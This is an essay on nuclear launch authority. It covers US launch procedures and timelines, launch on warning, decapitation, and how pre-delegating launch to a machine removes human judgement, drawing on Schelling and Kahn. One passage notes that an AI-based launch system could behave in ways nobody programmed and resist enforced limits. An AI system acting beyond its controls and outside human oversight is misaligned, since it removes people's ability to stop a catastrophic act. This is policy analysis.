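# Pre-delegating nuclear launch authority to machines, and how it differs from ordinary automation

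## How a nuclear launch is decided, and how little time there may be

Pre-delegation of nuclear launch authority means authorising nuclear use in advance, so that someone other than the head of state may order it if stated conditions hold. That authority usually goes to a military commander, but it can also go to a machine, a set of sensors, computers and radio links that sends the launch order itself once its sensors detect that the conditions hold. People then make the choice to launch before the crisis, when they write the trigger conditions and when they activate the system. The Soviet Union went some way towards this with Perimeter, a system it built late in the Cold War. Strategists disagree about whether machine pre-delegation makes nuclear war more or less likely. Some worry that without it, an enemy might expect to escape retaliation by killing the leaders who would order it, while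 others worry that with it, a false alarm could lead to a launch because no person would be in a position to question the warning.

The demand for delegating launch authority in advance comes from how governments order a launch now and how few minutes they may have to do it. More is publicly known about the American procedure than about any other.

### Authority and capability

Launch authority is the recognised right to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president may order the launch of any of the nearly four thousand weapons in the stockpile. *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study by Knight-Boyle for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper. The Defense Department restated it in November 2024. The president need not consult anyone. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but they have no general veto.

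American practice separates the authority to order a launch from the physical means of carrying it out. The president has a card with a code that proves who he is but does not unlock the weapons. The codes that release them are in the Pentagon's war room and a few alternate command centres, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018), by a former missile launch officer and persistent critic of the system. Submarine crews who had lost contact with Washington could still physically fire their missiles until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded control devices.

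Officials call the whole system nuclear command and control, or nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) distinguishes the two terms, as American doctrine does, using "command and control" for the exercise of the president's authority and "NC3" for the equipment, procedures and people through which he exercises it.

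### The American sequence

The response to an attack begins with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket engine within about a minute of launch. The data go to the war room, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, and Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. Analysts at NORAD and Strategic Command must then report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America.

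Analysts weigh the international situation as well as the signals. They also apply a two-sensor rule, described in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested from the Institute for Defense Analyses. Two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared and radar, must confirm a warning before analysts treat it as a viable threat. The ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, cannot detect an intercontinental missile until about ten minutes into its flight. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under pressure might order a launch before the radar data arrives.

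If confidence is high enough, the war room brings the president into an emergency conference by secure line from a bunker, an aircraft or a motorcade. The head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the possible responses. Other advisers speak if the president asks them to. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, key advisers often failed to join in time, and sometimes none did.

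A military aide who is always near the president carries a briefcase called the "football". It contains a book of strike options that planners have prepared in advance and lawyers have reviewed. A former aide compared the simplified list of options to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president may choose one of them, wait, or ask for a new one, though in a crisis planners have time to plan only a small strike.

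To order a strike, the president tells the war room which option he has chosen and reads out the code from a card that officials call the "biscuit". The war room then writes a message of about 150 characters containing the strike plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and the codes that prove the order is genuine. The message goes straight to the crews, who compare the codes with those in their safes. A squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each. A crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys, and two votes launch the missiles. On a submarine, four officers must take part. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

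Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, set out the timing for an attack by intercontinental missiles from Russia.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams report their first level of confidence |
| 4–9 | The war room notifies the president and calls advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president |
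| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves identity |
| 18–20 | The war room writes and sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

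A missile from a submarine close to the American coast could arrive in about fifteen minutes. Blair published no matching timetable for that case, but his figures for an intercontinental attack allow a rough one. In that attack, the first American missile leaves its silo five minutes after the president states a choice, and the last leaves after ten. If the incoming missile takes fifteen minutes, the president would have to choose by minute ten to launch any missiles before impact, and by minute five to launch them all. The first report from the warning teams arrives at minute four, which leaves between one and six minutes for notification, briefing and decision together. Blair (2007) put the shortest flight time at twelve minutes, in which case the president would have to order a full salvo by minute two, before the first report.

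Estimates of the president's own share of the half-hour vary. Blair's timetable allows seven minutes, and his 2018 article mentions high-threat cases in which the briefing shrinks to thirty seconds and the decision to six minutes or less. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) reports analysts' estimates of under ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gives two or three at best. These figures differ partly because the ten minutes include absorbing the information, while the two or three cover only weighing the options. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis calculate a ceiling by subtracting the launch process, two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines, from the flight time, which leaves eighteen to twenty-eight minutes for everything else, including detection and assessment.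 All of these figures are reconstructions, since no president has gone through the sequence with a real attack on its way.

Chambers and colleagues, who interviewed 33 current and former officials and other specialists, describe a president moving back and forth between assessing the situation and considering responses, always able to decline to fire. They object to portraying this process as a countdown to launch. The pressure to decide within minutes applies mainly to missiles in silos, which cannot move. Bombers can leave their bases given enough warning, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find. A president would face severe pressure only if an enemy launched a massive strike on American forces that looked likely to succeed, a scenario Chambers and colleagues consider extremely unlikely.

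### Launch on warning, launch under attack, riding out

A government that detects incoming missiles can respond in three ways. Launch on warning means launching when sensors report the missiles, before any has exploded. Launch under attack means launching while the attack is in progress. Riding out an attack means absorbing it, then retaliating with the weapons that survive.

American usage blurs the first two terms. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified records, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both during the Cold War as a launch between detection of an attack and arrival of the first warhead. The same account reports Blair's explanation that a distinction still arose because commanders who held authority in advance had to wait for confirmation that an attack was real. The Air Force's Strategic Air Command called this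 delayed response "launch under attack".

The research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) cites a description of *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, the Soviet term usually translated as launch on warning. In that description, Soviet leaders used the incoming missiles' flight time to decide and prepare, but could order a launch only after the first nuclear explosions on their territory. An American president can order a launch on sensor data alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) describes Russian leaders as able to decide on a launch-on-warning strike before any missile lands. This conflicts less than it seems to with the Soviet description, since a leader may decide before impact and still have to wait for explosions before giving the order.

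Official American policy is to keep the option of prompt launch without depending on it. President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning ruled out relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but told planners to leave Moscow uncertain. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack and can still choose to ride out an attack.

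Blair maintained that the procedures had the opposite effect, and called the decision process "quasi-automatic". He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that commanders never accepted riding out an attack at the operational level and built a system that drove the president towards launching first. Butler's testimony is strong evidence about the Cold War but weaker evidence about the present. Blair wrote in 2018 that exercises still put presidents under this pressure, while Chambers and colleagues wrote a year later that training had become more balanced and conference scripts more conversational. Because the procedures are secret, outsiders cannot determine which account is right.

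### Always and never

Feaver (2017), a political scientist at Duke University, told the Senate that an "always/never dilemma" is central to nuclear command and control. The United States must always be able to strike when the president orders it, even in the worst circumstances, or deterrence fails. It must also never suffer an accidental or unauthorised detonation, because even one "might trigger an escalatory spiral" (quoted in Duke Today, 2017).

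Engineers and planners use different safeguards to meet the two requirements. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, call these positive and negative controls. Positive controls, which make sure that an authorised launch happens, include launch on warning, pre-delegation and a fully automated launch system. Negative controls include a requirement that two people act together, tight limits on access to launch codes, and a posture of delayed retaliation.

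Many measures that help ensure a response to a real attack also make a mistaken launch more likely, and vice versa. Sensors never give certainty, so planners must choose how much evidence is enough. If they let the system act on less evidence, or sooner, they reduce the chance of a missed attack (a real one that goes unrecognised or unanswered) but raise the chance of responding to a false alarm. The two-sensor rule does the reverse, and it requires waiting for radar. The voting arrangement in the missile fields involves the same trade-off. Because two crews out of five are enough to launch, an enemy who destroys or cuts off three crews cannot stop a launch, and neither can the six officers in those three crews if they believe the order is a mistake.

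Chambers and colleagues identify two kinds of miscalculation that match the two halves of the dilemma: striking because of false or incomplete information, and failing to strike in time when a strike would have helped. They consider a massive launch in response to no attack extremely improbable, and worry more about a president misreading a war already under way.

If enough weapons can survive an attack, a president loses little by waiting for better evidence. By one witness's account, Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy, told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to make that possible. Both Blair and Chambers's team at the Institute want forces and communications that can survive an attack. Blair would also scrap the silo missiles and end launch on warning, since submarine missiles don't have to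 be launched quickly. Chambers's team would keep the option of prompt launch, because an attacker who cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to attack.

### Decapitation

Nuclear weapons that survive an attack are of little use if nobody is left to order their launch. A decapitation strike aims to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders who would order it or cutting the communications they would use to do so. The more strictly a state reserves launch authority to one person, the more an enemy might hope to gain by killing that person.

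Chambers and colleagues worry most about decision time being lost to a cruise missile or a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon aimed at the national leadership. Blair's timetable includes stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast. These would probably reach their targets undetected, which might leave the president no time to decide.

The United States has several partial safeguards against losing its president or its communications in an attack. A law of succession ensures that someone always holds the authority to order a launch. Airborne command posts can take over from the Pentagon and relay orders to submarines and missile crews. Even so, a president who doubted that he or the communications would survive might feel pressure to order a strike while he still could.

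Giving authority in advance addresses that fear. If a commander elsewhere may retaliate, killing the president gains the enemy much less, and the president has less reason to hurry. But it weakens the "never" side, because more people can now start a nuclear war, some of them with poor information. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan accepted that risk in some form. Their successors withdrew the arrangements as warning and communications improved, and General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had come to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Pre-delegation to a machine is meant to deal with the possibility that commanders, too, may die, lose contact or decline to act.

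### People and the loop

Three phrases describe how much control people keep over an automated system. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person actively approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a human supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone's approval, and no one is in a position to stop it in time.

In the American launch sequence, human analysts judge a warning, the president decides how to respond, and crews turn their keys. Software does much of the work between these steps. Saltini and colleagues describe algorithms that combine sensor data and characterise a threat, programs that present options and their consequences, and systems that compose the launch message after a person has made the decision.

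## Why handing over authority differs from automating a task

In the American launch sequence, software carries out some of the steps, but a person still has to decide whether to launch. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes programs that alert operators to possible missiles, programs that rapidly retarget missiles, and rockets that beam launch codes down to silos. A warning program can fail without starting a war if someone notices in time. In 1980 a faulty computer chip made the American warning system falsely show a Soviet attack. According to Chambers and colleagues, people caught that false alarm, and every other false missile warning up to 2019, before a president had to decide whether to launch.

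Pre-delegating launch authority to a machine can remove a person's chance to question a warning before missiles are launched. When a warning program reports incoming missiles, a person can treat the report as evidence and accept it, reject it or wait for confirmation. Once leaders have given a machine authority to launch, its finding that the trigger conditions hold is enough to launch the missiles. The sensors and code could be identical in both cases, but only in the first does a person have to agree to the launch.

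Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* why delegating launch authority also requires handing over the physical means of launch. A president delegates for a time when nobody can reach him, so a lock that needs a code from him would make the delegation useless. A commander with advance authority must hold everything required to issue a valid order, and so must a machine. While the machine is active, it holds both launch authority and the means of launching, which American practice normally keeps separate.

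### Five decision points

Who holds the decision under any arrangement depends on who writes the trigger conditions, who approves them, who activates the system, who judges whether the conditions are met, and who can still stop a launch. The table compares four arrangements on these points.

In the first case, a warning system advises leaders who plan to ride out an attack. If warned, they would take shelter and send bombers into the air. In the second, a president may launch on warning. In the third, a commander may launch if he loses contact with the president and an enemy has carried out nuclear strikes. In the fourth, leaders have activated a machine that will order a launch if its sensors detect a nuclear explosion in their country and it cannot reach the national command. This machine is imaginary, though it partly resembles accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system.

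| Decision point | Advisory warning system | President deciding on warning | Commander with advance authority | Activated machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the trigger conditions? | Engineers and officers set thresholds for an alert; there are no launch conditions | Engineers and officers set thresholds for an alert; there are no binding launch conditions | The president and advisers, in written instructions | Officials and engineers, as rules and sensor thresholds |
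| Who approves them? | Military commanders, for alerts only | Military commanders, for alerts only | The president | National leaders, who may not know the technical details |
| Who activates the system? | Nobody; it runs all the time | Nobody; the procedure is always available | Nobody; the instructions stand until a president revokes them | Leaders or senior officers, usually in a crisis |
| Who judges that the conditions hold? | Analysts assess the warning; leaders later assess the damage | The president, using the analysts' assessment | The commander | Nobody; software compares sensor readings with the conditions |
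| Who can still stop a launch? | The leaders, by giving no order | The president, by giving no order | The commander, by giving no order, or the president if contact returns | Only someone with a working override and time to use it |

In the first three arrangements, somebody has to act before any missile is launched, so nothing happens if the people responsible freeze, miss the call or cannot decide. An active machine launches the missiles unless somebody stops it.

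### One alarm under four arrangements

Suppose two nuclear states have been fighting a conventional war for four days. One state's satellites indicate that a dozen missiles are heading for its capital. One radar picks up several objects, but another that should detect them picks up nothing. Ten minutes later, contact with the capital fails, and nearby instruments record a flash, a pressure wave and a tremor. No radiation reading has arrived. A nuclear strike would explain all of this, but so would a conventional missile that hit an ammunition depot and cut the main communications cables.

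Leaders who plan to ride out an attack decide how to respond after it has happened. Those who survive, or their successors, can wait hours for aircraft and ground teams to measure radiation and report what kind of explosion it was. They will then know far more than anyone knows during the alarm, but they may also have lost missiles, communications or the people entitled to give the order.

A president who wants to launch before impact has to decide based on a satellite report and conflicting readings from two radars. He can also consider that the enemy has used only conventional missiles so far, or that its diplomats proposed a ceasefire that morning. The Carnegie Endowment sorts the possible outcomes by whether the attack is real and whether the president orders an immediate response. If the attack is not real and he holds back, the result is a close call.

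A commander given launch authority in advance still decides, after an explosion, whether to use it. According to Blair (2020) in *Loose cannons*, American instructions during the Cold War required both confirmed nuclear strikes by an identified enemy and the loss of contact with the leadership. A commander with such instructions has to work out whether the explosion is a confirmed strike. He might telephone an air base near the capital, try another line to the government or wait for a radiation reading.

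The machine's software compares the flash, the pressure wave and the tremor with stored thresholds, and detects that the link to the capital is dead. It then orders a launch if its designers decided that three of the four kinds of evidence were enough, but waits if they also required a radiation reading. The designers may have made that choice years earlier, while discussing how to keep the system working after an attack had destroyed some of its sensors. The country's leaders made the rest of the decision when they activated the machine, perhaps on the second day of the war, so nobody decides anything on the fourth day, when the software runs these checks.

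### From a judgement to a rule

People who write trigger conditions judge a whole class of events, rather than a single alarm as a president would, and they commit the country to the same response to every event in that class, including any they failed to imagine.

Feaver and Geers describe how hard it is to delegate nuclear launch authority even to a person. The president has to decide how far down the chain of command authority should go, how specific the instructions should be and how control returns to civilians afterwards, all for situations he can only dimly foresee. Specific instructions may fit the real event badly, while loose ones leave an officer a great deal of discretion over nuclear weapons. In a machine that follows fixed rules, designers have to replace that discretion with a number or a test.

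Setting some of those numbers is a policy decision. In 1975 Carl Builder and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, studied what it would take to launch missiles during an attack. Their report, since published by the National Security Archive, found that the government would first have to decide how serious an attack must look before anyone considered launching, and how much confidence in that assessment was enough. It also left open whether to require confirmed reports of explosions on American soil. A president can leave such questions undecided until an alarm comes, but anyone programming a machine has to answer them beforehand, and so fixes the balance between missed attacks and mistaken launches for every future alarm.

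Part of the decision therefore passes from leaders to designers. Leaders may approve the conditions without fully understanding them. In 1979, for example, American war planners added an option for launching land-based missiles under attack. William Odom, a military aide on the White House national security staff, found that it aimed the missiles at "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military targets. He believed the planners had given little thought to why they chose those targets, and recommended withdrawing the option. His memorandum probably never got past his superior. Feaver and Geers warn that politicians' beliefs about military doctrine tend to drift away from officers' understanding of it. Software could widen this gap, since few politicians could check the code themselves.

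### Human and machine delegates

Armies depend on obedience, but they leave subordinates some room for judgement. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes officers questioning orders that do not fit what they see, carrying out reckless orders slowly, and refusing those that are "manifestly unlawful". Writing about automated forces in general, he argues that a corrupt order from the top would meet no resistance if obedient machines replaced these officers.

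A commander with advance authority has even more discretion, because nobody above him is giving orders at the time. He can doubt a reading that fits badly with everything else he knows, and look for evidence that his instructions do not mention. In 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov reported a satellite warning as a malfunction, partly on a gut feeling.

Designers can build some caution into a machine by requiring different kinds of sensor to agree, adding a waiting period, having the software try several communications links, and letting headquarters cancel the launch. Each measure addresses a problem the designers foresaw. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based systems, which nuclear forces have used for decades, can follow only the rules they contain and often perform poorly in unfamiliar situations. Eisenhower wanted his commanders to agree on both "the letter and the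 spirit" of their instructions, but a rule-based machine can only apply its instructions as written.

A machine that learns from data might do better. One built on a large language model could take in news and diplomatic reports, and might detect that a warning made little sense in context. But its designers could no longer read its rules to find out what would trigger it. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, warns that several AI models working together can produce behaviour that nobody programmed. He also expects enforcing limits on AI agents to be far harder than directing them towards a task.

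People do not always use their judgement to hold back, and they can act on anger or ambition, which a machine does not have. Feaver and Geers point out that officers under attack may want to use their weapons before losing them, and that a commander who holds the codes can make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him. Blair recounts a story he heard from a retired general who had stood beside President Carter during an exercise. In the general's account, Carter reacted angrily to a simulated limited Soviet strike by ordering a huge counterattack that all but guaranteed a full Soviet response.

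A human delegate may refuse to launch, but nobody can count on that. Refusal could prevent a war if the alarm is false, but it could also mean that no retaliation follows a real attack.

### What can be wrong with the machine

A machine with launch authority may be flawed in several ways, most of them familiar from ordinary warning systems, and the simplest is sensor error. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, prepared a briefing for Henry Kissinger on whether the United States could rely on firing on warning. He wrote that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, and that a new satellite might produce one false alarm a year. Analysts who work with a radar like that learn to distrust it, but a machine acts on any reading that crosses its threshold unless another rule prevents it.

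Even with working sensors, a machine can launch wrongly if the conditions it was given are wrong. A rule that orders retaliation whenever a nuclear weapon explodes on national territory also covers an accident with one of the country's own warheads, and it doesn't require identifying the attacker. An American plan from the 1960s provided, in some circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of them. A commander working from the older plan might have spared a country that had done nothing, but a machine programmed with it would have attacked both.

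Designers also cannot test for situations they have not thought of. Horowitz and colleagues cite eight F-22 fighters that lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. Engineers can check small programs exhaustively. NASA's engineers came close to eliminating errors from the space shuttle's software, which had about 500,000 lines, but the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million. Nuclear warning has also had surprises. Blair reports that missiles able to change direction in flight have confused American warning systems, and that officials notified Presidents George W. Bush and Obama of ambiguous threats on several occasions as they unfolded. No such notifications occurred during the Cold War, when missiles flew more predictable paths. A machine designed then would have applied its old thresholds to the new missiles.

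Tampering with a warning system becomes more rewarding once a machine has authority to launch. Chambers and colleagues consider the possibility that a third party might hack the American warning system to create a false alarm. At present, the president would have to believe the alarm for it to lead to a launch. If a machine could launch on the same data, false data would be enough, and the hacker would not need launch codes. An enemy could also make the machine miss a real attack. Keeping the trigger conditions secret makes both kinds of tampering harder, but Feaver and Geers observe that a government has to reveal something about its arrangements for them to deter anyone.

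Correlated failures undermine requirements like the two-sensor rule, which are the usual protection against all of these flaws. In the 1970s, analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas called the chance of two different warning systems giving matching false alarms at the same moment "infinitesimal". Their reasoning holds if the two systems fail independently. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm during a given crisis, the chance of both is then one in a million. But if a shared fault, such as a software bug or a hacker with access to both, also has a one in 10,000 chance of setting them off together, a double false alarm becomes about a hundred times more likely.

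Five missile crews can each check a launch order separately, but if five copies of the same software replace them, all five will make the same mistake. Horowitz and colleagues add that automation tends to remove the slack between steps, leaving people less time to notice an error and step in.

### Does launch on warning already hand over the decision?

If a president has only minutes and relies on one or two sensors, he may do little more than approve what the sensors report. Blair held roughly this view, writing that launch on warning "turns humans into virtual automatons". He and his crewmate practised the launch procedure so often that they could launch by reflex within a minute or two of receiving an order. He also reported that in the two most frightening Cold War false alarms, the warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the three allowed, and lost their jobs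 for it.

General Lee Butler, the former head of the strategic forces, rehearsed for a missile attack every month for three years. In nearly every rehearsal, he recalled in *General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons*, the scenario began with one incoming warhead and grew to thousands, and the president had at most twelve minutes to decide. Officials who rehearse this way mostly practice choosing a response and get very little practice at rejecting a warning.

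Declassified records show that people inside the government had similar worries. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command thought firing on warning was the best military answer to a Soviet submarine attack on the missile fields, but called it "politically unacceptable". The National Security Archive suggests this was probably because firing on warning would have weakened the president's control. A defence panel wrote in 1970 that a president might not know for certain that an attack was under way until he had confirmation of nuclear explosions. Odom wrote in a 1979 memorandum that American warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the missile fields were under attack.

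A Pentagon study in 1978 accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but said that he "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". It also found that officials could have confidence in launching under attack only if authority could pass quickly to a well-briefed survivor whenever communications with the president failed. Three years later, another official study calculated that in a Soviet submarine attack on American command posts, the first strikes would land only three and a half minutes after the first missile appeared. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time, so a president could not order a launch on warning in such an attack.

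Chambers and colleagues reject the idea of a countdown to launch. They argue that even if the warning teams wrongly reported an attack, a massive missile launch would be the logical response in very few circumstances. In 1975, when Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, called launch on warning accident-prone, Kissinger suggested that officials could arrange the command system so that missiles were never launched without "presidential authority".

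The disagreement is about how often a person would reject a false warning. If *f* is the number of false warnings a year that reach the person deciding, and *r* is the share that person rejects, the expected number of mistaken launches a year is *f* × (1 − *r*). For a machine that nobody can overrule, *r* is zero. Lynn estimates that there is one false alarm a year. If, for illustration, every one of them reached the president, there would be a mistaken launch about once in a thousand years if presidents rejected 999 out of 1,000, and about once a decade if they rejected nine out of ten. Blair's evidence suggests that *r* is lower than officials assume, and he expects it to fall further in a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack. Chambers and colleagues think *r* is very high.

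Launch on warning is therefore close to pre-delegation if Blair is right about the pressure on presidents, though a person might still refuse. But designers can reduce *f* by demanding stronger evidence, so a machine that waited for confirmed explosions could cause fewer mistaken launches than a president who was ready to launch on satellite data alone. The insiders' criticisms count against giving anyone, human or machine, the authority to launch on evidence that poor.

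Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, took the argument to court. His lawyer told the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1985), according to an unofficial transcript, that launch on warning would delegate the president's power to wage war to a computer, which the Constitution did not allow. One judge restated the theory that if no human took part in the decision to strike, then the decision to put the system into operation was itself a decision to fight a nuclear war, which the president would have made without Congress. The court did not rule on this theory. It upheld the dismissal of the case because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported.

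### Is the machine only carrying out a human choice?

The judge's restatement can also be used to defend the machine. People write its conditions, approve them and activate it, so any launch carries out a human choice. On this view, leaders who activate the machine give nothing up. Feaver and Geers make a similar legal case for delegating to commanders. They argue that the instructions replace the order the president would presumably have given, so he keeps his legal authority while the commander gains the practical power to act. The president can also take back control if communications return.

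The choice does come from the president, but the machine's instructions match his order only if he would have given that order in the event that actually occurs. A president might approve a rule that three kinds of evidence are enough, and still refuse to launch on learning that an ammunition depot had exploded. By activating the machine, he gives up the chance to use anything he learns afterwards or to change his mind. An override preserves some of that chance, but only while he is alive and can reach it, and leaders would build such a machine precisely because they might be dead or unable to reach it. Supporters of automatic retaliation can accept this loss and argue that it is worth it. One of the judges in Johnson's case remarked that the technology to respond would be "a powerful deterrent" to an enemy thinking of shooting first.

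If people made the choice, they are also responsible for it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to "the authority and accountability vested in humans". Accountability is easiest to assign when a commander launches, because he made an identifiable decision and knew beforehand that he might have to answer for it. When a machine launches, responsibility is divided. Its engineers can say they built what officials asked for, the officials can say they relied on the engineers, and whoever activated it can say he never expected the launch conditions to be met.

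It may be impossible to hold anyone to account after a nuclear war, so the most important accountability has to come before the machine is activated. US presidential delegations of authority should appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but Feaver and Geers note that delegations of nuclear authority to people never did. Torges suggests borrowing safeguards from nuclear command for automated forces, such as requiring more than one party to agree before the force can act. For a launch machine, this could mean that several people must approve the trigger conditions and activate the system together. Torges expects commanders to resist such safeguards, because these limit their power and usually require their consent.

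## What strategic theory says about automatic retaliation

Governments threaten nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating cannot bring back the dead, and it may provoke a second attack on whatever is left. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND in the 1950s, thought that a president who had got over his anger might find that revenge made less sense than "trying to make the best of a bad situation" (reprinted in Wohlstetter, *Herman Kahn*, 2010). An attacker who expects the president to reason this way may doubt that he would retaliate.

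An attacker may also think that the leaders would want to retaliate but would be dead or out of contact. A machine can address this doubt by acting only once they are gone, and they can keep the power to switch it off until then. If the attacker doubts that they would be willing to retaliate, the machine can help only if they give up that power, because the attacker would expect them to use it.

### Commitment and the game of chicken

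In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats that people believe without proof from threats that need proof. Nobody doubted Churchill when he said the British would fight on their own beaches. Schelling thought the Soviet Union hardly needed to be told that Americans would fight if attacked. He was more concerned with threats made on behalf of allies, because he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would fire its missiles to defend France. Most proposals for automatic retaliation deal with an attack on the homeland, where a threat to retaliate is easiest to believe.

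Schelling proposed making doubtful threats credible through commitment, which means giving up options until one has little choice left. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, and an enemy who sees the bridge burning knows this. The Greek commander Xenophon placed his soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine, and wanted the enemy to think it could retreat easily.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. He wrote that if the United States could force itself to carry out a threat, and Soviet leaders understood this and were in control of themselves, the arrangement would not even be crazy, because the occasion to carry out the threat would never arise. The difficulty was getting Soviet leaders to believe it, since they would expect the Americans to reconsider and give them what Schelling's children called "one more chance".

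Leaders have sometimes talked as if they had made retaliation automatic. In 1959 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically". The French general Pierre Gallois thought this shrewd. Schelling granted that such displays could work, but thought the United States should get something "a little less idiosyncratic" for the $50 billion a year it spent on defense. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere would require "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. No machine was set up to carry out this threat, but Schelling believed that merely announcing the policy must have made all-out war somewhat more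 likely after a single explosion.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, compared nuclear brinkmanship to chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other along the middle of a road and the first to swerve loses. Each driver does best if the other swerves, and both do worst if neither does. A driver who locked his steering wheel in full view would win, provided the other driver saw it in time and had not just locked his own. Schelling argued that the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. A state that builds an automatic retaliation system similarly gives up its own ability to turn away.

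### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling (1980), in *Randomization of Promises and Threats*, part of a book first published in 1960, argues that a government can make a credible threat without making retaliation automatic. If it says only that it may retaliate, it admits that it still has a choice, and an enemy may guess that it will choose not to. But war can also start by accident, through a false alarm, a panic or a mechanical failure, and a crisis makes all of these more likely. An enemy who provokes a crisis therefore risks war even if he is sure that no president would deliberately start one. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". He defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating such a risk, and compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper further down, where a person may slip despite trying not to.

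Schelling's most extreme illustration was a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The owner tells the Russians that the wheel will spin once a day, that each spin has a stated chance of starting total war, and that he cannot stop it until they meet his demands. Schelling suggested that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is, because the Russians have less reason to hold out hoping the owner will give in first. The daily chance has to be small, or war might start before they have time to comply.

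An automatic retaliation system is supposed to launch only after an attack, but if a false alarm can also set it off, whether it launches depends partly on chance.

Schelling's argument also gives a reason to think automation is unnecessary. If governments can stumble into nuclear war, an attacker cannot be confident that a president with good reasons to hold back would do so. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, list self-control alongside accidents among the sources of risk in brinkmanship. A president who had just lost several cities might retaliate out of rage, as Carter reportedly did in an exercise, even if the same president, thinking calmly, would have held back.

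### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

*Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), reprinted from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, describes an automatic deterrent in its purest form and explains why nobody should build it. The device would cost perhaps $10 billion, and its only function would be to destroy all human life. It would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off. Kahn thought this would seem to be the ideal way to deter a direct attack, apart from the possibility of coding errors, which he considered important.

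Elsewhere in the book, Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine does well on the first few, but Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it adequately. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people and do so "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. He was also not satisfied with letting leaders decide whether to set it off, since he doubted governments would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He also thought building one would provoke an opponent more than almost anything short of an attack.

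Kahn had once been wary of discussing the idea in case some colonel drew up a requirement for the device, but he found that everyone rejected it. He believed most decision-makers would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or come close to surrendering, than build it. He also reported that most people preferred a system that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack over an invulnerable system with a 1% risk of accidental war.

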